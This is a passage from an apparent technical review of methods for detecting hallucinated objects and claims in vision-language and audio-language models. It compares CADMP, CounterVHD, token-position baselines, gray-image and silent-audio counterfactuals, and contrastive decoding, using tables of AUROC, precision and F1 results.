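Here pᵢ(x) is the share of image attention on patch x at layer i, so Kᵢ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between neighboring layers. Wen and colleagues call it attention drift. CADMP looks for the largest drift, takes the attention map from the layer just before it, and enlarges the map to the size of the image. It paints the 30 percent of pixels with the most attention gray, runs the same prompt and prefix again, and computes

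ΔP = P(token | image) − P(token | masked image)

Wen and colleagues expect a large drop when the object is real, because the mask hides the evidence, and a small drop when it is hallucinated, because the word came from the language prior. They also expect more drift for hallucinated objects. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B's output for 5,000 MSCOCO images, average drift was higher for hallucinated objects in the middle layers, around layers 8 to 16.

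ΔP is a difference between probabilities, so it can't exceed the original probability and partly measures the model's confidence. If masking each object named in the invented dog caption had the same effect as removing the whole image, the probability of "dog" would drop by 0.75 and that of "leash" by 0.38, although the log-ratio ranks "leash" higher.

A small neural network, trained on labeled objects, combines the two parts. It takes every drift value (31 for LLaVA-1.5-7B), the two probabilities and ΔP as input, and outputs the hallucination score.

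### What the mask adds

Wen and colleagues had three models caption 5,000 MSCOCO images and labeled the objects with CHAIR. They split the data by image, so objects from one caption never appeared in both training and test sets. The table shows AUROCs. Internal confidence looks for the object's name in the hidden states of the image tokens, and GLSim compares the object's representation with those of the image and its regions. SVAR adds up attention to the image, and DHCP is a classifier trained on the attention weights themselves.

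| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL-2.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.715 | 0.636 | 0.618 |
| Entropy | 0.726 | 0.654 | 0.624 |
| Internal confidence | 0.765 | 0.661 | 0.727 |
| GLSim | 0.529 | 0.683 | 0.615 |
| SVAR | 0.809 | 0.742 | 0.825 |
| DHCP | 0.818 | 0.720 | 0.788 |
| CADMP, masking only | 0.728 | 0.661 | 0.578 |
| CADMP, drift only | 0.857 | 0.803 | 0.863 |
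| CADMP, both | 0.874 | 0.826 | 0.871 |

The full detector is clearly the best here, but nearly all its advantage comes from the drift. Masking alone is only slightly better than negative log-likelihood for two models and worse for the third. The masking features include the original probability, which by itself ranks objects exactly as negative log-likelihood does, so the masked run adds very little on its own.

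Adding the masking features to the drift raises the AUROC by 0.008 to 0.023. Some of that gain may come from the original probability, which needs no second run. Combining the drift with that probability alone would show how much, but the ablation doesn't include this version.

The size of the mask also matters little. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, masking anywhere from 10 to 50 percent of the image gave AUROCs between 0.872 and 0.880. The default setting scored 0.874 in the main comparison and 0.880 in this one, a difference almost as large. Masking the most-attended region worked better than masking a random, central or least-attended region of the same size.

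Wen and colleagues don't compare the local mask with a fully gray image. The closest evidence is Park and colleagues' test on whole answers, where masking the attended patches worked slightly better than using a blank image.

The GLSim baseline looks too weak for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.841 for it on MSCOCO captions from the same model, compared with 0.529 here. However, the two studies' figures for entropy and negative log-likelihood differ by only about 0.01. DHCP is a fairer comparison because it also learns from labels, and CADMP scores 0.056 to 0.106 higher.

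CADMP's lead is smaller on yes-or-no questions. On POPE, its AUROC was 0.814 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 0.811 for entropy, but entropy did better for InternVL-2.5-4B, with 0.832 to CADMP's 0.811. One reason may be that a correct "no" has no object region to hide. On similar questions about Pascal VOC, another annotated image set, CADMP had the highest AUROC for all three models, from 0.921 to 0.949.

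### Changing the claim instead of the scan

CounterVHD starts by having GPT-4.1-mini list the visible things that a response mentions, such as organs and lesions. For each one, a store of radiological knowledge supplies an alternative that should not occupy the same place in the scan. A grounding model, which locates things named in text, then draws a box for the original claim and another for the alternative. Song, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B for this job on 33,266 medical examples. The score is

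U = 1 − (s⁺ − IoU × s⁻)

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the grounding model's confidence in the two boxes. IoU, intersection over union, is the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A high U indicates a hallucination.

Suppose a response mentions the left kidney and the scan shows both kidneys. The grounding model finds each kidney with a confidence of 0.9, the boxes don't overlap, and U is 0.1. Now suppose the scan shows only the right kidney, and the grounding model draws the same box for "left kidney" and "right kidney", again with a confidence of 0.9. The overlap is 1, so U is also 1. Without the altered claim, the two cases would get the same score.

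In one published case, the false claim was "a normal right kidney". The grounding model's confidence was 0.536 for this claim and 0.954 for the alternative, "thoracic cavity". U was 0.815, which implies an overlap of about 0.37. Without the alternative, U would have been 0.464, below the threshold of about 0.6 that best balanced recall and precision.

The test set has 1,904 pairs, each with a scan and a report written by one of four models. About half of the reports contain a hallucination. The ranges below cover the four models. UniHD and FaithScore are earlier detectors that also use other models to check a response.

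| Method | CT recall | CT precision | MRI recall | MRI precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting GPT-5.1 | 57–71% | 53–65% | 66–80% | 59–75% |
| UniHD | 79–94% | 53–59% | 66–92% | 45–48% |
| FaithScore | 49–58% | 61–66% | 34–46% | 63–68% |
| CounterVHD | 60–63% | 60–68% | 92–97% | 90–94% |

CounterVHD's MRI results are excellent, but on CT scans, which make up 59 percent of the test set, it misses almost four in ten hallucinations, and at least three in ten of its flags are wrong. FaithScore is more precise on the CT reports from Gemini 3 and Grok 4, although Song, Qin and colleagues write that CounterVHD has the highest precision for both kinds of scan.

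Even the MRI results may not hold for ordinary reports. The experimenters induced the hallucinations with labels that rule out the correct one, and CounterVHD tests a claim by replacing it with an alternative that rules it out. The induced errors were therefore the kind CounterVHD was built to find. *HalOmi* showed that a similar match between artificial errors and a detector can change the ranking of methods.

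The altered claim helps more when CounterVHD measures confidence by sampling several boxes for the same claim and averaging their overlap. It raised this version's AUROC from 0.357 to 0.881. Without it, the sampled boxes tended to agree more closely for false claims than for true ones. In the version that uses the probabilities of the box coordinates, the altered claim raised AUROC only from 0.840 to 0.876.

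### Misread objects react to the mask

Local masking does not solve the problem of misperception. In the invented dog caption, hiding the strap would make "leash" much less likely, just as removing the whole photograph does.

Such cases may be common. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, masked the image regions that received the most attention for each hallucinated object and had LLaVA-1.5-7B write the caption again. Across 500 images, about two hallucinated objects disappeared for every one that stayed. Those that disappeared often came from blurry or ambiguous regions, such as a dark rectangle that the model called a cell phone. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) reports that blanking a small set of suspect image tokens removed 74 percent of hallucinated objects.

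These figures seem to conflict with Shen and colleagues' finding that most hallucinated objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions hardly depend on the image. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues let the model write a new caption, while Shen and colleagues kept the original words. A new caption also changes the prefix, so when a misread "dog" disappears, a "frisbee" that followed from it may disappear too. An object can also disappear because the new caption describes something else. The two-to-one ratio therefore probably overestimates misperceptions, but it helps explain why CADMP's masking features are weak on their own.

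Once the region is known, a detector can check what it contains. Wang and colleagues translate the hidden states of the three most-attended image tokens into words and compare them with the object's name. For the "cell phone", the dark patch did not translate into anything like a phone. This check found hallucinated objects with 79 percent precision and 80 percent recall, compared with 65 and 72 percent for SVAR. It needs no second run to detect an error, but it would miss a hallucinated object if the model misread the image so badly that the image tokens also translated into that object's name. The false "bench" in Tan and colleagues' skateboarding picture may be such a case.

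Another option is to check the claim's truth separately. *Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called CoEV on chest X-ray reports. CoEV masks the region for each claim and also judges whether the claim is correct. Masking alone gave an F1 of 0.546, the truth check alone 0.599, and both together 0.611. Masking alone would accept a false claim that disappears when the region is masked, but the truth check can reject it.

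CounterVHD may catch misperceptions because it uses a second model to check what is in the scan. It doesn't measure whether the first model used the scan at all, so U is not a counterfactual-effect score. CounterVHD will miss a misreading that both models share.

### What each detector has to trust

CADMP depends on the model's attention to locate the object. Wang and colleagues found that real and hallucinated objects received about equally strong attention in layers 20 to 27 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a clear peak in attention doesn't mean the object is in the image. If the attention for a real object falls mostly on its surroundings, the mask leaves the object visible, so a correct word looks unsupported.

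CounterVHD relies on a grounding model that may draw a box for something absent. *PROVE* (2026) gives an example in which several grounding methods responded to the query "car" when the picture contained no car. The altered claim partly guards against this error, but only when its box overlaps the original claim's box. If the grounding model confidently places an absent lesion away from the altered claim's box, U stays low.

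Hiding the right region may not remove all the evidence either. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Gurram (2026) erased lesions from scans by filling them with matching tissue. Nine leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, still reported 41 to 62 percent of the erased lesions. However, two trainee physicians who didn't know which images had been edited also called a finding present in 54.7 percent of their readings of images with erased lesions. Some of those calls may be mistakes, but others suggest that signs of the lesion remained. So if a model still generates a word after the region is masked, the word doesn't always come from the language prior.

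Gurram also made a control image for each lesion by erasing a patch of the same shape elsewhere, and subtracted the rate at which a model denied the finding in these control images. CADMP could use the same control to separate the effect of removing the object from the effect of adding a large gray patch, though this would require a third run.

Both detectors need more computation as the number of objects grows. Removing the whole image takes one extra pass for an entire caption, while CADMP needs a separate mask and another pass for every object. CADMP also needs labeled objects for training and access to the model's attention weights. CounterVHD works with the output of any model, including commercial systems, but needs one call to extract the claims and at least two groundings for each claim. With ten claims, and a main box plus five sampled boxes per grounding, it would run its 2-billion-parameter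 grounding model 120 times, though each run outputs only a box.

### Words with no region of their own

Many errors don't concern whether an object is present, as Liu and Wan found in video captions. If a caption says "three dogs" and the picture shows two, hiding the dogs will probably make "three" less likely, but it would also make a correct "two" less likely. Likewise, hiding a man and his umbrella removes the evidence for "holding", whether he is holding the umbrella or standing next to it.

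On AMBER's yes-or-no questions about relations, CADMP had an AUROC of 0.731 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 0.554 for entropy. On questions about attributes, which include color and number, CADMP scored 0.808 and entropy 0.790. The questions already name the relation or attribute to check, so these results don't show that CADMP can find the false word in a caption. They also don't separate the effect of the mask from that of the drift.

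CounterVHD's formula doesn't suit words like "two" and "three". "Two dogs" and "three dogs" refer to the same part of a picture, so their boxes would overlap almost completely and even the correct count would get a high U. CounterVHD's knowledge base avoids this by allowing only alternatives that occupy different places.

Removing the whole image may be the better test for relations. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that an intervention developed for hallucinated objects also worked on relations in three of five models but had little effect on attributes. The paper suggests that false relations, like many false objects, come mainly from language priors, while false attributes may come from imprecise visual features. If so, a model would often still generate a false "holding" without the image, but a wrong color would tend to look well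 supported by the image.

Statements that something is absent or normal are also difficult to localize. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes CLEAR, a successor to CoEV. CLEAR blurs the region for each phrase in a medical report or answer, or the whole image if the grounding model finds no region. Negated or normal phrases, such as "no focal consolidation", appeared in 80 percent of its false alarms and 87 percent of its misses. These shares don't prove that CLEAR does worse on such phrases, because they are common in radiology reports, but blurring part of a clear lung is unlikely to stop a model from calling it clear.

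## Perplexity, word position and blank images

CADMP and CounterVHD need extra runs for every object they check, whereas negative log-likelihood and entropy can be computed from the run that generates the caption. The extra runs are worthwhile only if they find errors that these two signals miss, so their value depends on how good the signals are and which errors they catch.

### The case for uncertainty in 2021

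Early evidence suggested that a model's uncertainty could help detect hallucinated words. In *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, Xiao and Wang (2021) tested four captioning models trained on MSCOCO. In all four, the share of object words that were hallucinated rose with the entropy of the model's prediction. They found the same for verbs, which they labeled by hand. With a transformer, the design closest to today's models, 3 percent of verbs were wrong when entropy was at most 0.8 and 44 percent when it was above 4. In the other three models, no verbs were wrong when entropy was at most 0.8.

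Xiao and Wang start from the formula for entropy, which adds up a term for every word in the vocabulary, whether or not the word suits the picture. If the unsuitable words have almost no probability, their part of the sum is close to zero. But their part can also be small when an unsuitable word is very probable. In the invented dog caption, "frisbee" is false and has a probability of 0.90, yet it adds only 0.09 to the entropy. Entropy can also be high because several suitable words share the probability, and Xiao and Wang note that the formula does not imply a strict relationship between entropy and hallucination.

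They also trained several copies of each model and split the entropy of the averaged prediction into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual copies. Epistemic uncertainty is the remainder, which is large when the copies disagree:

epistemic uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

For two copies, this is exactly the Jensen-Shannon divergence that Hoche and colleagues compute between runs with and without the image, but the interpretation is the opposite. Disagreement between two models given the same picture is a warning sign, while disagreement between one model's predictions with and without the picture suggests that the word depends on the picture. Both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty correlated only weakly with hallucination, at 0.27 to 0.36 and 0.13 to 0.30 respectively.

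In one example that Xiao and Wang picked out, the caption has a woman holding a cup and a cake, and the entropy at "cake" was 5.29. Candles in the background looked like cakes. A counterfactual-effect score would probably not flag this misperception.

These captioners wrote one short sentence per picture. Current models write whole paragraphs, and there the evidence for uncertainty is weaker.

### Seven detectors and a word counter

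Chen and colleagues tested seven detectors on detailed captions that six open models wrote for 5,000 MSCOCO images. Negative log-likelihood and entropy use only the output probabilities, while the other five use the model's internal signals. Three of these, internal confidence, GLSim and SVAR, were among the baselines for CADMP. The other two are Contextual Lens, which takes the highest similarity between a word's hidden state and that of any part of the image, and PAS, which adds up the word's attention to earlier words of the caption.

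They compared all seven with a baseline that uses only the number of tokens in the caption before the object first appears. It rates later objects as more likely to be hallucinated.

| Detector | Average AUROC | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.703 | 0.410 |
| Entropy | 0.719 | 0.422 |
| Contextual Lens | 0.732 | 0.434 |
| Internal confidence | 0.762 | 0.481 |
| GLSim | 0.795 | 0.493 |
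| PAS | 0.812 | 0.487 |
| SVAR | 0.813 | 0.504 |
| Token position | 0.797 | 0.455 |
| Token position ÷ caption length | 0.805 | 0.490 |

A random detector would have an average AUPRC of 0.214. Position beats both uncertainty measures by a wide margin and comes within 0.02 of the best internal signal on AUROC. For the two LLaVA-1.5 models, position divided by length has the highest AUROC of anything in the comparison, about 0.85. (Dividing by length requires a finished caption, so this version can't guide a model while it writes.)

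The word-position baseline is weaker for newer models. For Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma 4 E4B, the best internal signal outperforms position by 0.04 to 0.08. Entropy is also weaker on these models, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.69, compared with 0.83 on the older InstructBLIP.

How well position detects hallucinations also depends on the images. On Objects365, a dataset with more kinds of object, its average AUROC falls to 0.660, with only 0.57 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.56 for Gemma. Chen and colleagues still call position competitive on this dataset. For those two models, that is mostly because negative log-likelihood and entropy also do hardly better than chance, while the best internal signals reach about 0.72. Every detector should therefore have to beat position as a baseline, but position is too unreliable to use as a detector itself.

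Some published results look less impressive when compared with word position alone. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) proposes a score based on attention to the image and reports an AUROC of 0.766 for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 MSCOCO images, compared with 0.749 for the strongest earlier method it tested. The score also beat several measures of output uncertainty. But position alone scored 0.834 for the same model in the study by Chen and colleagues. The two studies used different samples of images, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.07.

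The detector in *Beyond the Global Scores* does better, with AUROCs from 0.86 to 0.94 across three models. It combines two signals, how widely a word's attention is spread over the image and how closely the word's hidden state matches any one region. The paper includes no position baseline. Attention to the image weakens as a caption goes on, so a classifier trained on attention could learn position indirectly. The detector's lead over SVAR is also uncertain. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, SVAR has an AUROC of 0.75 in the main comparison but 0.85 in a supplementary one. Adding both new signals to SVAR in the supplementary comparison raises the AUROC to 0.89.

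### Deleting the earlier sentences

A detector can agree with position without depending on it, since hallucinations really do come late. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues took objects from the fifth sentence of a caption or later and changed what came before them in two ways:

- They deleted all the earlier sentences, which moves the object to the start of the caption but also removes the content of those sentences.
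- They replaced each earlier sentence with filler of about the same length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." This removes most of the content but leaves the object roughly where it was.

A detector that depends on position should give the object a lower hallucination score after the deletion and about the same score after the replacement. If the score fell by 1.0 after the deletion and by 0.3 after the replacement, position would account for 70 percent of the drop after the deletion.

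For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the actual shares were about 20% for Contextual Lens, 67% for GLSim, 93% for SVAR and 98% for PAS. Internal confidence did not change, because it uses only the image's hidden states. The PAS result follows partly from its definition, because PAS adds up attention to earlier caption words and has less to add when there are fewer of them. SVAR probably has a similar problem, because attention weights sum to one, so attention to earlier words leaves less for the image.

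Negative log-likelihood and entropy moved the other way or stayed the same. Chen and colleagues suggest that removing a word's context makes the word harder to predict, and so makes it look more suspicious. In the newer models, the internal signals depended less directly on position.

### Asking for small objects first

Word position may help detect hallucinations because models usually describe large, obvious objects first and small ones later, when the models are also more likely to be mistaken. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking the models to begin with the smallest, least obvious or hardest-to-see elements. To keep the comparison fair, they mainly scored objects that appeared in both the new and original captions.

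LLaVA-1.5-13B now hallucinated much earlier in its captions. Word position did no better than negative log-likelihood and entropy, and SVAR and PAS fell close to chance. Internal confidence, Contextual Lens and GLSim, which all compare the word with the contents of the image, overtook them. The drop was similar for LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP and smaller for the other three models.

With the opposite request, to start with the most obvious objects, position divided by length had the highest average AUROC of all, at 0.818. (For LLaVA-1.5-7B, every figure under this prompt is identical to the figure under the ordinary one. The paper takes this as a sign that the model is insensitive to the wording, but a copying error is also possible.)

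A request for small details first is realistic. Someone who can't see well may already know they are in a kitchen and want to know what is on the counter. A detector that had learned to flag words because they come late in the text would be of little use to them.

If the size explanation is right, some late hallucinations occur because the model could barely detect small objects, rather than because of the language prior. Sun and colleagues, whose classifier also benefited from word position, attributed late errors mainly to the preceding text.

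### Sorting hallucinations with a gray image

Chen and colleagues then tested which kind of hallucination each detector catches. They had generated the captions by always choosing the most probable token, so every hallucinated word was the model's top choice with the real image. They measured each detector separately on language-based hallucinations, where the word was still the top choice with a gray image, and on image-sensitive ones, where it was not.

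For LLaVA-1.5-13B, all five internal-signal methods beat negative log-likelihood and entropy on language-based hallucinations, with AUPRCs higher by 0.12 to 0.24. On image-sensitive hallucinations, the two uncertainty measures matched the best internal-signal method and beat some of the others by up to 0.11. For Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B, the uncertainty measures beat all five internal-signal methods.

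This fits the example of the cake and the candles. When a model misreads something, its probabilities often reflect some uncertainty, while its hidden states and attention may look much as they would for a real object. But when the preceding text supplies the word, as with "frisbee", uncertainty does not help detect the error.

The image-sensitive label is the less reliable of the two, since a prediction may change simply because a gray image is an unfamiliar input. Chen and colleagues point out that this could only add misclassified words to the image-sensitive group. If the model predicts the same word with a gray image, it very likely doesn't need the picture at that point, although an earlier misreading of the picture may have led to the word.

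In another test, they gave each detector only the run with the gray image and kept the captions and labels the same. A detector that relies on the original image should then perform no better than chance. Negative log-likelihood, entropy and internal confidence fell to chance in nearly every case. SVAR and PAS kept most of their performance with the two LLaVA models and InstructBLIP, so with these models they could find many hallucinations without the original image. The results varied by model. For example, SVAR was sensitive to the image with Qwen3-VL-8B but less so with the newer Qwen3.5-9B.

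### What the split implies for the counterfactual-effect score

Chen and colleagues left out all methods that need two passes, including those that subtract one run's output from another's, so we can only infer what their results mean for the counterfactual-effect score.

Language-based hallucinations should mostly have low scores and image-sensitive ones high scores, but there are exceptions because the split depends only on which word is most probable. Suppose a hallucinated word has a probability of 0.95 with the real image and 0.30 with the gray one. If it is still the most probable word with the gray image, it counts as language-based, although its score is 1.15. If another hallucinated word's probability falls only from 0.42 to 0.40, but a different word's rises to 0.45, the hallucinated word counts as image-sensitive with a score of 0.05.

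Apart from such exceptions, the score would be good at finding language-based hallucinations, which the internal signals and position already detect well, and poor at finding image-sensitive ones, on which negative log-likelihood and entropy do comparatively well. It might even do worse than chance on image-sensitive hallucinations, because none of them survive the gray image, while some correct objects do, such as a table after "sitting at a".

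How well it would do overall depends on the size of the groups. If a detector compares both groups with the same correct objects, its overall AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = s × AUROC on language-based + (1 − s) × AUROC on image-sensitive

where s is the language-based share of all hallucinations. Suppose the score had an AUROC of 0.90 on the language-based group and 0.40 on the other. It would match entropy's average of 0.719 if s were about 64 percent, and position's 0.797 if s were about 79 percent. Chen and colleagues do not state the shares in the text of the paper or its appendix, so their results don't settle whether the score would reach either level.

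Correct objects matter just as much. Consider a detector that simply flags every object that the image hardly affects. If this covers a share h of the hallucinated objects and a share c of the correct ones, then

AUROC = ½ (1 + h − c)

In the LLaVA-1.5-7B captions that Shen and colleagues studied, c was above one half. Even if h were 1, this simple detector's AUROC would have been below 0.75, while word position reached 0.834 on the same model. The full score could do better than the simple detector because it also ranks objects within each group.

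The gray-image experiments already contain both values that the score subtracts. Negative log-likelihood is a fair detector with the real image and close to useless with the gray one, but the difference between the two values could still be useful. If the model splits its probability between "couch" and "sofa" in both runs, the subtraction cancels that uncertainty and leaves a cleaner signal. If the gray-image run adds mostly noise, the difference will be a worse detector than the real-image value alone. The result depends on how the two values vary together from word to word, which a researcher could test with the public code by subtracting one set of values from the other.

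A limited search found no published AUROC for the plain difference in log-probability on labeled object words in captions. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues instead test their detector that needs less computation, part of which converts each image token's hidden state into word probabilities and reads off the probability of the object. The closest results, for the visual score in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* and the masking part of CADMP, are modest, and neither is a test of the plain difference.

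### Combining the signals

Detectors that catch different errors should work better together. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of scores into a probability, on captions of 5,000 other images. They started with word position and added the detectors in groups. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

| Signals in the ensemble | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Token position | 0.51 |
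| + SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| + Contextual Lens and GLSim | 0.61 |
| + Internal confidence | 0.66 |
| + Negative log-likelihood and entropy | 0.71 |

AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.89. SVAR and PAS, the best two single detectors on average, add almost nothing once position is known. Negative log-likelihood and entropy, two of the weakest, add 0.05 even though they are entered last, so that their gain reflects only what all the other detectors missed. This is expected from the gray-image experiment, because the uncertainty measures remain effective on hallucinations where the internal signals lose their advantage.

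The result of the last step does not hold for every model. Negative log-likelihood and entropy also clearly helped with LLaVA-1.5-7B, but less with the other four models. With Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B, nothing added after Contextual Lens and GLSim helped much.

The counterfactual-effect score would also be worth testing in an ensemble. It gives the two log-probabilities equal and opposite weights, which may not be the best ones. A logistic regression that received both log-probabilities separately could learn its own weights. If the weight on the gray-image run were close to zero, the extra pass would not be worth making.

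Wang and Lai used a stricter test of whether one signal adds to another. They sorted the objects that Qwen3-VL-8B named into six bins by how strongly the model confirmed each one when asked about it separately. Within a bin, the confirmations are nearly equal, so telling real objects from hallucinated ones depends mostly on another signal. The AUROCs within the bins ranged from 0.49 to 0.87 with the confirmation alone, and adding hidden states raised them to between 0.60 and 0.90. Sorting objects into bins by position and computing the AUROC of the counterfactual-effect score within each bin would likewise show whether the score adds anything to position, which takes less compute to measure.

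### HaloProbe's treatment of position

An ensemble that includes position can lean on it too heavily, because position is so easy to learn. *HaloProbe* guards against this by keeping position and repetition in a separate model. If f is the main classifier's probability that an object is correct, and g is the separate model's, the combined probability is

p = f g / [ f g + (1 − f)(1 − g) ]

If the internal signals give f = 0.80, an early object with g = 0.95 ends up at 0.99, and a late one with g = 0.60 ends up at 0.86. Position changes only the starting odds, so the internal evidence counts equally in both cases.

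The separate model should include repetition because captions repeat correct objects more often than hallucinated ones. Repetition also distorts comparisons of attention, because a model attends to the image more when it first names an object than when it repeats the name, and hallucinated objects are more often first mentions. When the researchers compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in average attention between correct and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

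With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the complete detector had an AUROC of 0.935. The researchers measured what each kind of signal contributes by replacing the others with random noise.

| Signals kept | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position, repetition and first mention | 0.817 |
| The same, plus confidence | 0.828 |
| The same, plus attention | 0.929 |
| Attention and confidence only | 0.921 |
| All | 0.935 |

Confidence here means the entropy, the highest logit and the highest probability, so it measures roughly the same thing as negative log-likelihood and entropy. It adds only 0.011 to position and repetition, and 0.006 once attention is included. The gain of 0.05 in the ensemble is larger, but the results are not directly comparable because the measures and the attention signals differ. SVAR and PAS reduce attention to one number each, while *HaloProbe* uses 4,096 values covering every layer and attention head.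 Those values may already contain much of the information that confidence would otherwise add.

The row without position and repetition is still influenced by them, because attention changes as a caption goes on. A better check is to balance the test data by position, as was done for the training data. This lowered the main classifier's AUROC from 0.923 to 0.877, so most of its performance did not depend on position. A classifier trained on unbalanced data had almost the same AUROC on the balanced test, 0.876, but lower accuracy (72.5 percent against 77.6). Balancing the training data therefore mainly improved the threshold for separating correct from hallucinated tokens.

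Objects at unusual positions in a caption remain difficult to classify. *HaloProbe* tested hallucinated objects from tokens 10 to 30 and correct ones from tokens 110 to 130, the reverse of the usual order. Its method averaged 62.3 percent accuracy across the two groups, compared with 52.7 percent for an ordinary classifier and 50 percent for guessing. Captions that begin with small objects would contain many such cases.

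Position matters more when a detector has to decide which words to delete. *HaloProbe* used GPT-5 to remove the objects its detector flagged in 500 captions while changing as little else as possible. The share of captions with a hallucination fell from 51.6 to 17.6 percent, while the F1 for naming the right objects stayed at about 75. Without position and repetition, 37.4 percent of the captions still contained a hallucination, although the AUROC dropped by only 0.014. AUROC depends only on the ranking, but deletion also needs a threshold that suits each part of the caption. A counterfactual-effect score with one fixed threshold would have the same problem, because the image's average effect on a word shrinks as the caption gets longer.

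## Silent audio as the comparison

Audio models also name things that are not in the recording, and a silent clip can serve as the comparison for them, as a gray image does for vision models. Audio researchers have used silence mainly in contrastive decoding, to change the text a model generates, and much less to detect hallucinated tokens in finished text.

### From noisy pictures to silence

Contrastive decoding began in text generation. Its inventors contrasted a large language model with a smaller one to reduce repetition and drifting off topic, as Grace, Huo and Wang recount in *Adaptive Perturbation Selection for Contrastive Audio Decoding* (2026). *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) introduced a version for images, called VCD. Models given a noisy copy of the image more often hallucinated objects that were common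 in the dataset, so the paper uses the noisy run as a guide to what the language prior would supply.

Hsu, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding*, applied the same subtraction to sound. Their counterfactual input is a recording of the same length in which every sample is zero. At each step, the model ranks the next token by

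(1 + a) × logit with the recording − a × logit with silence

where a sets the strength of the correction and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Suppose a clip contains a barking dog, the question is whether a cat is meowing, and the model has only two candidates for its first token. With a = 1 and invented logits:

| Token | Logit with recording | Logit with silence | Adjusted logit |
|---|---|---|---|
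| yes | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| no | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

With the recording, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.62. With silence, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.92, so the recording made that answer less likely. After the subtraction, the probability of "yes" is 0.18.

Unlike a gray picture, silence is a fairly natural input, and the question has a correct answer for it. Nothing meows in a silent clip, so an accurate model would answer "no", and subtracting that "no" would push its answers about real recordings toward "yes". The correction reduces false claims only if the model tends to answer "yes" when given silence. *TAD* (Chang, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2-Audio, given silence, leaned toward "yes" on most questions, whether or not the original recording contained the sound.

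Noisy pictures had the opposite effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that the model answered "yes" to only 28 percent of one set of POPE questions when the picture was noisy, compared with 39 percent for the real pictures. VCD therefore raised the share of "yes" answers to 46 percent. The correct share was 50 percent, so accuracy rose from 87.1 to 88.6 percent. On another set, where the model already said "yes" too often, the same shift toward "yes" lowered accuracy from 80.9 to 78.0 percent.

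### Correcting a token and flagging it

A detector compares scores between positions in a finished text. Contrastive decoding compares candidate tokens at a single position and adds the chosen one to the prefix for both runs, so it needs an extra pass for every token instead of one for the whole text.

A method can also improve answers even when its scores don't help detect hallucinations. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) took the questions about pictures that a model had answered "yes" and measured how far the contrast moved each answer toward or away from "yes". This shift equals the counterfactual-effect score of "yes" minus that of "no". If it detected hallucinations, false "yes" answers would get lower values than true ones. For VCD, the AUROC was 0.523, indistinguishable from chance. It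 was 0.639 when a misleading instruction replaced the noise and 0.691 when the second run kept only the least informative image tokens.

These results are poor for something so close to the basic score, but the test is hard because it excludes every question on which the picture had already led the model to say "no".

### When "no" looks like better listening

Hsu and colleagues tested audio-aware decoding on about 30,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a sound is present, half of them about absent sounds. They chose the absent sounds in three ways: at random, from the most frequent sounds in the dataset (popular), and from the sounds that most often occur with those in the clip (adversarial). Their main measure is F1 with "no" as the target class, because they care most about whether the model rejects absent sounds.

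With random absent sounds, SALMONN-7B's F1 rose from 0.233 to 0.737 at a = 1. Part of that gain came from a sentence in the prompt telling the model to focus on the audio, which raised F1 to 0.564 by itself. On Clotho-AQA, a set of general questions about everyday recordings, setting a = 0.5 improved accuracy by 5 to 10 points over the three models' default answers, but this gain also includes the effect of the prompt.

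Any general shift toward "no" raises this F1 for a model that answers "yes" too often. On a balanced set, a program that always answers "no" without listening has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. The table shows Chang and colleagues' results for Qwen2-Audio, with a = 1 for both correction methods. TAD is their extension of audio-aware decoding.

| Method | Random: accuracy | Random: F1 | Popular: accuracy | Popular: F1 | Adversarial: accuracy | Adversarial: F1 |
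|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.593 | 0.395 | 0.503 | 0.361 | 0.469 | 0.281 |
| Audio-aware decoding | 0.762 | 0.736 | 0.483 | 0.499 | 0.441 | 0.425 |
| TAD | 0.841 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.558 | 0.465 | 0.494 |
| Always "no" | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.667 |

On the two harder sets, F1 rises substantially, but accuracy stays near or below chance. The model outputs "no" more often on these sets but is no better at identifying which sounds are present. Accuracy clearly improves only on the random set.

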